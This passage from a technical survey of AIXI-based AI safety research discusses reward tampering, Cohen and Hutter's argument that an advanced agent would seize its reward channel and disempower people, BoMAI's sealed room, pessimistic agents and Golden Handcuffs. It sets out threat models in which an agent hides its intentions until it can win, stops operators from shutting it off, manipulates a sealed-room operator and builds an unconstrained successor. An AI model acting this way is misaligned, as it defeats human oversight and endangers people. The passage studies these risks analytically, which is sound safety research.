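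The agent can test the models by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Suppose the box displays 0.6 and the paper shows 1. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The camera reads the paper, so the agent receives 1 and drops the distal model. Cohen and Hutter explain in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that the agent from then on tries to maximise the number its camera reads.

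Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how long the agent expects to act. Suppose it has *n* steps left, earns 0.6 per step by improving the world, and gives the proximal model a weight of *p*. The test costs it one whole step's reward. If the proximal model turns out to be right, the agent leaves the paper in place and earns 1 per step. Ignoring the chance that somebody removes the paper, the agent gains from the test when

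$$0.4\,p\,(n-1)>0.6,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n-1>\frac{1.5}{p}$$

If the agent gives the proximal model a weight of 1%, it should run the test when it has more than 151 steps left. With a weight of one in a billion, it would need about 1.5 billion steps. An agent with only five steps left should leave the camera alone unless the weight, *p*, is above 0.375.

The box in this example is right about the world by assumption, so the designers have not chosen a bad measure. Cohen therefore dislikes the common term "specification gaming", which suggests that a more careful choice of reward would solve the problem. In his view, any reward must reach the agent through some physical process, and the agent may be able to interfere with that process.

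### Why the agent would compete with people

A sheet of paper with a 1 on it, held in front of the camera, gives the agent perfect reward only until somebody takes it away. Cohen and Hutter argue in The Conversation that the agent would never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 for ever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all damage the camera. If one precaution raises the probability from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, another may raise it further, and the agent's goal includes no penalty for using energy. People also need energy, for example to grow food, so the agent would compete with them for it even if its goal did not involve harming them.

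An interviewer for Hear This Idea asked Cohen why the agent would not simply rewrite its own memory so that the reward always reads 1. Cohen replied that the operators would notice and switch the machine off, so the agent would still have to stop them. He also doubts that a weaker agent would tamper on a smaller scale. If it cannot prevail against its operators, it would lose its future reward when they noticed the tampering, so it does better by carrying out its task. Good behaviour by such an agent is therefore poor evidence of what it would do with more power. His reasoning doesn't cover tampering that nobody notices, which even a weak agent might manage.

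Cohen does not expect other AI systems to be reliable guards. An advanced agent could offer them the maximum reward for ever if they did not interfere, and guards that maximise reward would have no reason to refuse. Two equally capable agents could also share the work of protecting their rewards, since one system for deflecting comets would serve both. But this argument applies only to guards that would take over their own rewards if they could, not to guards with some other goal.

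### The six assumptions

Cohen presents the argument, which is not a theorem about AIXI, as a chain of six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent. He names conditions under which most of the assumptions would fail.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A narrow task that the agent can do well without working out its goal as it goes |
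| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account | An agent with a deliberately different way of planning |
| 3. It has no strong initial bias towards the distal model | A chess program |
| 4. Testing the two models costs little | An agent that counts only the next few rewards |
| 5. Its range of actions is wide enough to make taking control possible | An agent in a sealed room that can communicate only with its operator |
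| 6. It can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win | Cohen gives no exception |

The argument depends most on the third assumption. Greater ability makes most of the others more likely to hold, because a more capable agent forms better hypotheses, plans better and finds experiments that give up less reward. But two equally capable agents with different priors can give very different weights to hypotheses that fit the data equally well.

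Cohen accepts that the assumption fails for chess. The hypothesis "winning gives reward" is much simpler than one that includes the Earth, a computer that simulates a chess game, and a way to interfere with that computer. If the second hypothesis takes 100 more bits to describe, AIXI's prior gives it about $10^{30}$ times less weight, and a rational agent would never use a move to test it. But an agent that works in the physical world needs a detailed model of cameras and computers anyway, so it takes few extra bits to name the camera as the source of reward instead of the box.

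One of the interviewers suggested training the agent to ignore false readings. Operators would occasionally cover the camera and press a button to mark the resulting rewards as invalid. Cohen replied that a modified proximal model, "what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", also fits the data. This version is more complex, though, and he would like researchers to find out whether enough such measures could make an agent disregard it.

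Suppose the measures add 20 bits to the proximal model in the earlier calculation. Its weight falls from 1% to about one in a hundred million, and the agent needs over 150 million steps, instead of 151, to justify the test. At one step per second, that is about five years instead of two and a half minutes. This would protect people from an agent with a short life, but an agent that plans over centuries would still run the test.

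AIXI does not always satisfy the assumptions. For example, a dogmatic prior that predicts permanent punishment for touching the camera would stop it from ever running the test. But with an ordinary prior and a long horizon, AIXI has no built-in reason to prefer the box to the camera, and the proximal model is true.

### Reward as evidence about a utility function

An earlier paper, Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proposed removing the incentive to tamper by having the agent treat reward as evidence about a utility function, which gives a value to each state of the world. The function belongs to a principal, the person or program that issues the rewards, and the agent does not know it in advance. Hibbard's agents also judge the state of the world rather than the reward signal, but their designers have to specify the utility function by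 hand. Everitt and Hutter wanted designers to be able to teach it through rewards.

In their model, the principal observes the state *s* and issues the reward *u*(*s*). The agent's sensor may then change that number, so the observed reward *r* can differ from it. The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, *B*, covers which state each action leads to and which reward the agent will observe there. The second, *C*, covers which utility function is the true one, and therefore how likely each reward would be if the sensor were accurate. The value of an action *a* is

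$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\,\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\;\mathbb{E}_C\bigl[u(s)\,\big|\,s,r\bigr]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_C$ is the average over the candidate utility functions, weighted by the agent's beliefs about which is the true one. The agent works out what it would believe about the utility function after each reward it might observe, and uses those beliefs to judge the state.

Everitt and Hutter prove that this alone makes no difference. Once the agent observes *r* in state *s*, only utility functions with *u*(*s*) = *r* remain. The average therefore always equals *r*, and the agent makes the same choices as an ordinary reward maximiser.

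A chess program that is unsure whether it should win or lose illustrates the problem. It gives a weight of 2/3 to a utility function that values a lost game at −1, and 1/3 to one that values it at 1. Both functions value a neutral position at 0. If the program loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, it will conclude from the reading that losing was the goal all along. This plan therefore has a value of 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position. The program has no false beliefs about the board, but it has manufactured evidence for the goal that is easier to reach.

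Their solution is to permit only actions for which the two sets of beliefs agree:

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\qquad\text{for every reward } r \text{ and every state } s \text{ that the action may lead to}$$

If the chess program loses and rigs its sensor, *B* assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1. *C* assigns it only 1/3, because the program is only one-third confident that losing is good. These probabilities differ, so the program may not take the action. The designers don't have to list forbidden actions or find the part of the agent's memory that records whether the sensor is working.

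For permitted actions, the beliefs the agent expects to hold after seeing its reward are, on average, the beliefs it holds now. The value of an action then simplifies to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\;\mathbb{E}_C\bigl[u(s)\bigr]$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the calculation, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is less than 0, so the program avoids losing.

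The agent can still learn from the reward it actually receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Tampering with the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

An agent built to maximise the last formula directly would never learn what the principal wants if *C* stayed fixed. If the designers updated *C* after every reward, the agent's goal would change each time, and it would have a reason to prevent its future self from learning.

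### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter tested the rule in a small simulation with 20 states. Each state combines one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the sensor, which can report the reward accurately, reverse its sign, always show −3 or always show 3. Rewards are whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there are 10 candidate utility functions. The agent acts once, by choosing one of the 20 states.

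The reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor shows 3. The agent with the consistency rule worked out its prior over utility functions to high precision, then chose among the actions the rule permitted, which under most settings led only to states with an accurate sensor. This shows that a program can apply the rule and that the rule excludes the obvious ways to cheat. However, the agent started with a correct model of all four conditions, so it did not have to discover anything about its sensor.

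The designers must supply the following:

- a model that predicts the states and rewards that follow each action, as in any reinforcement learning that plans ahead;
- a set of candidate utility functions, with a prior over them that agrees with this model whenever the sensor is accurate;
- in practice, a few states in which they know that the sensor is accurate, so that they can derive the prior from the model.

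With 10 utility functions and seven possible rewards, at least two such states are necessary, and two well-chosen ones were enough. Everitt and Hutter do not know how to derive the prior for an unlimited set of utility functions, or how much a small mismatch between the two sets of beliefs would matter. Their proof covers one action followed by one reward, so it doesn't yet apply to an agent that takes many actions.

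The rule removes the reason to tamper but does not prevent every kind of tampering. For instance, if all the candidate functions value a position at 0, the rule permits an action that leaves the sensor stuck at 0 there. Somebody else might also interfere with the sensor, but Everitt and Hutter assume that it stays accurate unless the agent deliberately alters it.

A more serious difficulty is that the candidates might include "utility is whatever the sensor shows". This function fits every reward the agent could observe, whether or not the sensor is accurate, so no evidence counts against it. It is the 2022 proximal model written as a utility function. Everitt and Hutter suggest that its prior weight might be too small to affect the agent's choices, and even that the class of all computable utility functions might carry no substantial risk. If Cohen's third assumption is right, an advanced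 agent would give the function enough weight to affect its choices unless its designers found a way to exclude it.

### Whether trained systems approach AIXI

The agents in these arguments maximise an explicit quantity by definition. Developers of current AI systems instead train a neural network by adjusting it to produce highly rewarded outputs more often. Nobody writes reward into the network as a goal, so a theory of reward maximisers may not describe the trained network.

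AIXI Labs, a safety research organisation that Wyeth helped to start in 2026, claims in its founding announcement that agents which keep learning from reward over long horizons will converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. The organisation acknowledges that this claim needs a more rigorous basis, and that it does not know how closely these agents will resemble AIXI or how they will get there. Its open questions include how an agent that is part of the world reasons about its own improvement, and how limited computing power affects a preference for simple hypotheses.

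Wyeth takes what the announcement calls a modest stance, that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problem of aligning a superintelligence. This stance is easier to defend, because a model can clarify a problem without predicting how any particular system will behave. But it gives less reason to expect a trained system to seize control of its reward.

A commenter on the announcement finds it plausible that somebody could define a series of agents that approach AIXI, but sees little reason to expect that the systems companies train will do so. In AIXI's problem, reward is the goal, whereas developers use reward as a signal to get behaviour they want for other reasons. On this view, the 2022 argument shows only that an algorithm designed for AIXI's problem is a bad solution to the developers' problem.

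The commenter would model the developers' problem as an assistance game, in which a machine must help a person whose goals it has to learn from what that person does. Companies now train networks on large amounts of human-made data, then with rewards for separate tasks, delivered through a channel that is fairly hard to tamper with. The commenter expects companies to keep this method because it conveys what they want reasonably well, and to move to longer tasks only if it continues to do so.

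Cohen partly answers this objection by applying his argument to agents that infer goals from human behaviour as well. Such an agent might conclude that people act to get the things they value, or that they act so that a record of human-like actions enters the agent's machine. If the second were true, the agent could produce that record more reliably by taking over the machine. Cohen concedes to Hear This Idea that the agent may be more likely to dismiss the second hypothesis in this case. The commenter points out that people know their own observations pass through eyes and ears, and still learn what others want. The objection is therefore stronger for assistance games than for plain reward, because the second, proximal hypothesis requires people to have acted in order to produce a recording.

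The prediction about companies is less certain because it depends on them noticing when the signal has stopped working. In Cohen's account, an agent that intends to take over its reward behaves well until it can succeed.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes a system but does not become its goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza, for example, would be one if it chose the reward without pizza over eating pizza unrewarded.

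Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO let a system act, then adjust the network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. If a cleaning robot never covers its camera during training, then training never directly strengthens that behaviour. The robot may end up with a habit of cleaning, or a preference for clean floors, without any representation of reward. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to algorithms of this kind, which do not plan with a model of the world.

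In the discussion below the essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a commenter points out that AIXI maximises reward and that systems like AlphaGo, which search through possible moves, already contain a component that does so directly. The commenter expects future AI to combine such search with learned habits. Turner agrees with several of these points and repeats that AIXI maximises reward in theory, but he objects to treating AIXI as an architecture that anybody has produced.

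Cohen thinks the disagreement is partly about words. If a chess program "just wants to win", he would say that a very strong initial bias has convinced it that reward comes from winning. In his terms, the third assumption fails for Turner's systems. This clarifies where the two disagree, but it does not establish which bias training produces.

His more substantial reply concerns systems that must work out new goals as they go. Suppose an agent plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 rounds of each. To do well, it must learn early in each game what counts as success, and it can learn this only by treating some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence. It could then interfere with that observation, even if nobody calls it reward. The argument is persuasive for a general assistant that receives new kinds of work, but it does not apply to a system that repeats a familiar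 task.

The interviewers also raised a comparison with evolution, which favours people who leave many descendants, though few people make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only on lives that people have actually lived, so it has not had time to adapt human motives to contraception or sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate situations in which a habit would fail to maximise reward, and correct the habit in advance. This reply relies on the kind of planning that Turner's note excludes, so Cohen and Turner could each be right about different algorithms.

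In a comment on his essay *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth replies that the two kinds of system are becoming more alike. He grants that present systems do not receive rewards while they are in use, but says companies want them to work on longer tasks and to keep learning, perhaps with many updates during a single job. A competent system could then tell from those updates how well it was doing, and developers might also show it the reward directly. Such a system would be in much the same position as AIXI, although it might still pursue something other than reward.

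He considers three ways this could happen. The feedback could work differently after training, so that the old goal no longer made sense. The system could reflect on its own nature and stop caring about reward. Or it could have pursued a substitute from the start, one that matched reward until something in the world changed. The last two worry him less than they once did, because training rewards success across a very wide range of tasks. He asks why a change of date, for example, would overturn a system's goal without also destroying its abilities. He remains unsure about all of this, and does not think developers should proceed as if there were no problem.

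The comparison with abilities is the weakest step in his argument. Training can correct a false belief about how the world works because the belief makes the system fail at some tasks, but a substitute goal that agrees with reward on every training task causes no failures to correct. Similarly, the agent with the camera cannot tell from past rewards whether the box or the camera is their source. Observers of a trained system cannot tell from its past success whether it pursues the task, the reward or something that has so far accompanied both.

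Wyeth considers a superintelligence dangerous by default, whether or not it pursues reward. If it does, Cohen's argument applies. If it pursues some other goal, safeguards that control an agent through its expected reward could fail without warning.

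## Pessimism and mentors as safeguards (2019–2026)

An agent that keeps exploring every possibility eventually destroys itself if it can, and a capable reward maximiser has reason to take over the source of its reward. Between 2019 and 2026, Michael Cohen and several co-authors designed three agents to avoid these dangers. In each design, a trusted mentor does the exploring, and the agent's planning method is supposed to remove the benefit of seizing power. None of the three is practical to run, so the case for them depends on theorems and their assumptions.

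### An agent that plans for one episode

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter described Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which acts in episodes of a fixed number of steps and maximises only the reward of the current episode. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the text it prints, types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator asks to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0.

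Suppose an episode has 100 steps and, at step 40, BoMAI persuades the operator to go out and build a device for it. BoMAI gives up the reward for the last 60 steps, and the device comes too late to affect the first 40. The device might help in later episodes, but BoMAI gives those no weight in its present plan, so power over the outside world is useless to it.

No information may leave the room during an episode. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between them and explosives that go off if the pressure rises. They also consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, and find that a person blocks only about one neutrino every few years.

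BoMAI explores only by handing all the decisions in an episode to a human mentor, who is not the operator. The chance that it does so is set at the start of each episode, in proportion to how much BoMAI expects to learn about the world and the mentor's policy. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the chance falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor, provided that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among its hypotheses.

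### The memory cell

The paper points out a gap in the argument about the door. BoMAI might model its reward as the number stored in a certain memory cell of its computer, rather than the number the operator enters. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit all the evidence, just as those about the box and the camera did.

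The remedy is a prior that penalises memory use within an episode. Each of BoMAI's hypotheses is a program that can use unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed number of cells during one. Every extra cell multiplies the program's prior weight by a constant factor below 1. A program that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode needs cells only for the room, while a program in which BoMAI's actions change the outside world in time to affect the same episode's reward has to keep track of both. If that takes 50 more cells and the factor is one half, the penalty makes the second program's prior weight about $10^{15}$ times smaller. As long as the two programs make the same predictions, experience doesn't change their relative weights.

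The designers can bring the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models as close to 1 as they like by making the penalty severe enough. The proof assumes that every accurate but harmful model needs more memory during an episode than the true model does, so a single exception would invalidate it.

As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues examined ten tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of reinforcement learning test problems. For each task, they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median. A car task with two variables needed a network 20 units wide, and a difficult walking task with 24 variables needed 1,600. The easier version of the walking task also has 24 variables but needed only 400, so difficulty matters as well as the number of variables. The assumption concerns every accurate program, but even a perfect correlation would describe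 only typical networks.

The theorem also covers only the long run. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to plan anything dangerous. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still makes only informal claims about this early period.

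Inside the room, BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think operators could manage this, for example by asking in a later episode for the best argument against an earlier proposal. They are more concerned that BoMAI might demand a high reward and threaten some harm outside the room, without caring whether the harm then happened. They argue that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving. But an operator who did not realise that he was carrying out BoMAI's plan would have no reason to stop.

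### Judging plans by their worst plausible outcome

A sealed room may suit a machine that answers questions, but not one that must act in the world for years. The paper that proved the theorem about dangerous exploration also proposed Mentee, an agent that works outside such a room and leaves exploration to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues report that Mentee outperformed both its weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents in a simple environment with traps. Even with a mentor exploring, an agent's model of the world may be wrong about an action nobody has tried, and the agent may take that action because the model predicts a high reward for it.

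*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this danger by changing how the agent judges its policies. The agent selects models of the world in order of their current weight, starting with the most probable, until the selected models cover more than a chosen fraction β of its belief. It then values each policy by the worst result any of these models predicts, and follows the policy whose worst result is best.

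Suppose an agent has three models with weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A familiar action is worth 0.6 in all of them. A new action is worth 0.9 in the first and third models but 0 in the second. An ordinary Bayesian agent values the new action at about 0.84 and takes it. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps the first two models, values the new action at 0 and stays with the familiar one. With β at 0.8, it keeps only the first model and takes the new action.

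Such an agent would rarely try anything, so it needs a mentor to show it better policies. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and estimates how well that mentor would do in that world. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every policy has a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the chance of asking the mentor falls to zero.

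The safety theorem states that if the agent is pessimistic enough, then with high probability it will never be the first to cause a given event *E*, although the mentor may be. The proof compares the true environment μ with a twin, μ<sub>E</sub>, which makes the same predictions until *E* happens and then gives a reward of 0 for ever. The ratio of their weights therefore stays at its initial value, $c_E$, until *E* happens. As long as the agent keeps the twin among its models, any action that would cause *E* has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent must choose another action or ask the mentor. The theorem holds even if nobody has described *E* to the agent or knows what *E* is.

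The probability that this protection fails at any point in the agent's life is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

If the true environment starts with a weight of 1% and the twin has a thousandth of that, a failure rate of at most 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true environment gains weight. If its weight rises to 50%, a β of 99.9995% is enough.

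The theorem requires the agent's hypotheses to include both the true environment and a twin for every event that matters. Cohen and Hutter meet this requirement by including all models that run within certain limits of time and memory, so the theorem covers only events that a program can recognise within related limits.

The agent can outperform its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0.5, the agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time, however high β is. Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform people at many tasks, because people often overlook patterns that their evidence makes 99% certain. This argument is informal. The safety theorem may require a much higher β, and at 99.99999%, for example, the agent could rely on far fewer patterns.

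Cohen and Hutter also suggest that pessimism might discourage an agent from taking over its reward. Suppose the agent keeps two models, one in which reward comes from a camera and another in which it reflects how satisfied the operators are. Tampering with the camera is worth little in the second model, so a pessimistic agent does not try it. Cohen and Hutter do not claim to have settled the matter. The protection lasts only while the second model remains plausible, and an accident that blocked the camera might refute it.

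### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler way to produce similar caution. Its agent maximises expected reward under a universal prior, as AIXI does. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows a reward of −*L*, where *L* is a large number that the designer chooses. The agent never receives this reward, but it can't rule out that something it has never done would bring −*L* at every later step. After a long run of high rewards, it has little to gain from a new plan and much to lose.

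Suppose *L* is 99 and the agent's present way of acting has a value of 0.95. A new plan promises a perfect reward of 1 from now on but has a probability *q* of leading to −99 for ever. Its value is

$$(1-q)\cdot 1+q\cdot(-99)=1-100q$$

This is less than 0.95 if *q* is above 0.0005, so the agent refuses the plan once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.05%. An agent whose worst possible reward was 0 would accept a chance of up to 5%.

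The agent also hands control to a mentor whenever the value of its best plan is −1 or lower. If *L* is 99, even an otherwise perfect plan has a value of −1 when *q* is 2%.

| *L* | Largest chance of disaster the agent accepts | Chance of disaster, under its best plan, at which a mentor takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | Never |
| 9 | 0.5% | 20% |
| 99 | 0.05% | 2% |
| 999 | 0.005% | 0.2% |

The method depends on the agent already doing well. With *L* at 99, an agent whose present value is 0.5 would accept a 0.5% chance of disaster, ten times the chance it would accept at 0.95.

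The threat resembles the one in a dogmatic prior, but it applies to anything new, and the mentors regularly show the agent what happens when it acts differently. Ebtekar and Cohen add that designers could get the same effect by keeping rewards between 0 and 1 and giving missing probability a value of −*L*. That would be a case of the Choquet integral, which Wyeth and Hutter used to treat missing probability as ignorance.

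### How often the mentors act

The low-value rule is one of two triggers for handing over to a mentor. It lasts for a single step, after which the agent checks again. The other trigger is random. At step *t*, the agent starts a mentor run with probability η(*t*), chooses one of its mentors by fixed odds, and lets that mentor act for *H*(*t*) steps. The paper's main theorem uses the schedule

$$\eta(t)=t^{-1/3},\qquad H(t)=\frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}$$

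where γ is the discount factor. The runs become rarer but longer, much like the random bursts in Lattimore and Hutter's agent, except that a trusted policy chooses the actions. They have to be long because a mentor's policy may pay off only after many steps.

The average gap between runs is about 1/η steps, so random runs take up a share of about *H*/(*H* + 1/η) of the agent's time. With γ at 0.99, the figures are:

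| Step | Chance of starting a run | Length of a run | Mentors' share of steps | Age at one step per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 1% | 230 steps | 70% | 12 days |
| $10^9$ | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% | 32 years |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.01% | 461 steps | 4% | 32,000 years |

Ebtekar and Cohen are right that the mentors' share of actions goes to zero in the limit, but the agent itself chooses most of its actions only after about 22 million steps, so a human mentor would be needed for a long time.

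The low-value trigger fires only a limited number of times on average, at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

For *L* = 99, γ = 0.99 and a true environment with weight $2^{-100}$, this is about 690,000 steps. The bound assumes that the true rewards are never negative. An agent with a universal prior may take extremely long to become confident that no disaster will ever happen, but it learns much sooner that none is likely in the near future, which discounting makes count most.

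### The regret bound

Ebtekar and Cohen describe the agent's regret against its best mentor as growing no faster than about $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$ over *T* steps, for any ε above zero. They measure regret at each step as the gap between the value of following the best mentor from then on and the value of the agent's own policy. The theorem limits the sum of the squares of these gaps, so the number of steps with a gap of at least ε grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$. Over $10^{12}$ steps, $T^{2/3}$ is $10^8$, or one step in 10,000. The sum of the gaps themselves could still grow as fast as about $T^{5/6}$, which is also slower than *T*.

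This goes further than the 2020 result, which gave no rate and allowed only one mentor, but the new bound contains large constants. No gap can exceed 1, so the sum of squares cannot exceed *T*, and the theorem is informative only once its bound falls below *T*. With one mentor and the same values of *L*, γ and w(μ) as before, this takes about $2\times10^{19}$ steps, or over 700,000 years at a million steps per second. The agent may do well much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

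As in asymptotic optimality, the gaps are also measured from the agent's situation at the time, so this kind of regret doesn't count what the agent permanently loses if a mentor leads it into a trap.

### Novelty as stopping complexity

The safety theorem requires a definition of a new situation. Ebtekar and Cohen use stopping complexity, which Vovk and Pavlovic introduced in 2017 and Andreev and colleagues in 2018. Stopping complexity is the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts exactly at the present moment.

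A moment is novel if its stopping complexity is low, meaning that a short program can halt at exactly that moment. For example, when a robot that crosses a bridge every day rams the railing for the first time, the program can be "halt when the railing sensor first registers an impact". An uneventful moment at step 738,511 has no such short description, so a program that halts there probably has to contain the step number, which takes about 20 bits.

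The agent's prior makes it pessimistic at moments with low stopping complexity. For every program that describes the world, a longer one runs a stopping program alongside it and gives a reward of −*L* forever once the stopping program halts. Until then, the two make identical predictions, so experience doesn't reduce the longer program's weight relative to the original's. The shorter the stopping program, the larger this relative weight. At a sufficiently novel moment, these hypotheses together lower the value of every plan to −1 or below, and a mentor takes over.

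Let *K*(*E*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell from a history whether the event *E* has just occurred. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the agent's own optimising policy never causes *E* before a mentor has done so. The constant *C* is a fixed overhead that doesn't depend on the event. If the event happens anyway, perhaps by accident, a mentor takes over at the next step and can shut the agent down.

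A larger *L* extends the protection beyond the first occurrence. If *L* is a thousand times the required minimum, the optimising policy can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences. Under the theorem, the event then counts as familiar enough for the agent to cause it.

The required *L* grows exponentially with the length of the description. An *L* of 99 covers only events for which *K*(*E*) + *C* is at most about 6.6 bits, which is hardly enough to describe anything. Even with a higher *L*, the theorem may not cover the robot's railing. If *K*(*E*) + *C* is 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text, *L* must be about $10^{30}$. An agent with a present value of 0.95 would then refuse any plan with more than a 5 in $10^{32}$ chance of permanent disaster. The limit on low-value handovers would rise to about $10^{34}$ steps, too high to show that they are rare in practice. The agent may well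 be cautious about many events that the theorem does not cover, but nobody has proved how many.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that a higher *L* makes the agent more conservative. They say experiments are needed to find out whether any setting is both safe and useful for real tasks.

### What the guarantees require

The mentors have to be safe because, under the theorem, they can be the first to cause any event. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that mentor safety needs study, since a mentor may take over partway through a course of action that another policy began. A surgeon who would never start a reckless operation might still do harm if she took over one midway. Having several mentors improves the performance guarantee but weakens the safety guarantee, because the least careful mentor can set a precedent for the agent.

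A harm must also have a short description in terms of the agent's record of actions and percepts. "The pressure gauge passes its limit" might qualify if *L* were large enough, but "the patient agreed because the agent misled her" would take a far longer program, if anyone could write one. Harm that builds up gradually is also difficult, because each small step resembles the last and the total becomes a new event only when it crosses a threshold that a short program can specify.

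The measure does not distinguish good new events from bad ones, so it counts a cure that no mentor could find as unprecedented, just as it does a disaster that no mentor would cause. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that the agent may be unable to achieve what its mentors cannot. They suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that these are safe.

The limits on regret and on low-value handovers assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and they weaken as that environment's weight falls. The safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs does not need this assumption, because its proof holds for any history the agent might observe. This improves on the 2020 agent, whose safety bound depends on the weight of the true environment.

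Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that the agent is not computable. Restricting it to events that a program can recognise quickly, as Cohen and Hutter did, would make it computable but still very slow. They hope that neural networks approximate universal induction well enough for developers to adapt the method, but even then the proofs would not apply to a trained network.

They also concede that the agent might build a successor without its constraints. The optimising policy plans as if no mentor will ever take over, so it has no reason to resist a handover. But a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. Building a successor would be an unprecedented event, so the safety theorem would apply if a short enough program could detect it in the agent's history. That program would have to distinguish a successor from any other software the agent might write.

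## Agents that model themselves as part of the world (2023–2026)

An agent that might build a successor or meet a copy of itself needs beliefs about programs like its own. AIXI's definition does not allow for such beliefs, because its hypotheses take its actions as input and never contain the process that produces them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches a screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him, and nothing in the game can overwrite his policy.

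Suppose AIXI controls a robot in a warehouse, and a second robot runs the same software. A program on AIXI's list can describe both machines down to their circuit boards, but it cannot treat the first robot's circuit boards as the source of AIXI's choices, because it receives those choices as input. It also cannot compute what the second robot will do, since that robot runs AIXI too. And because AIXI updates its beliefs only on percepts, it learns nothing from its own decision to turn left about which way an identical machine is turning at the same moment. An embedded agent, by contrast, treats itself, including its policy, as part of the world it predicts.

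### Predicting actions and percepts as one sequence

The most direct repair is to let Solomonoff's predictor forecast the whole history, both actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call an agent that plans with these forecasts joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed that it would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail. They had reason to doubt it, because Solomonoff's error bound requires that some program on the predictor's list generates the sequence, and joint AIXI's own actions are harder to compute than anything on that list. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

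In the test environment, each action is 0 or 1, and the reward equals the action. AIXI's ordinary mixture learns this rule with a limited total error, whatever the actions are. But there is a sequence of actions, which no computer program could generate, for which the probability joint AIXI's mixture gives the correct reward falls short of 1 by a fixed amount infinitely often.

They also proved that rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 removes the fault in every deterministic computable environment. The probability of the correct percept then approaches 1, even against an adversary. Together, the two results show that the lost probability belongs to programs that match the history so far and then stop, because rescaling would not have helped if it had gone to the wrong reward. If missing probability means death, joint AIXI would keep expecting to die in an environment with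 no danger.

The common objection that a directly embedded AIXI cannot learn has been established only for the worst case, because Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the adversary's actions itself. They doubt that rescaling also works in environments that involve chance, but leave the question open. Another common objection, that AIXI lies outside its own class of hypotheses, still applies to both AIXI and joint AIXI. Reflective oracles solve that problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think this approach may be underappreciated.

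None of the repairs so far resolves the objection about limited resources. An agent with a reflective oracle still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves its own hardware or code. The most fully embedded model is Orseau and Ring's from 2012, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

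### Self-AIXI

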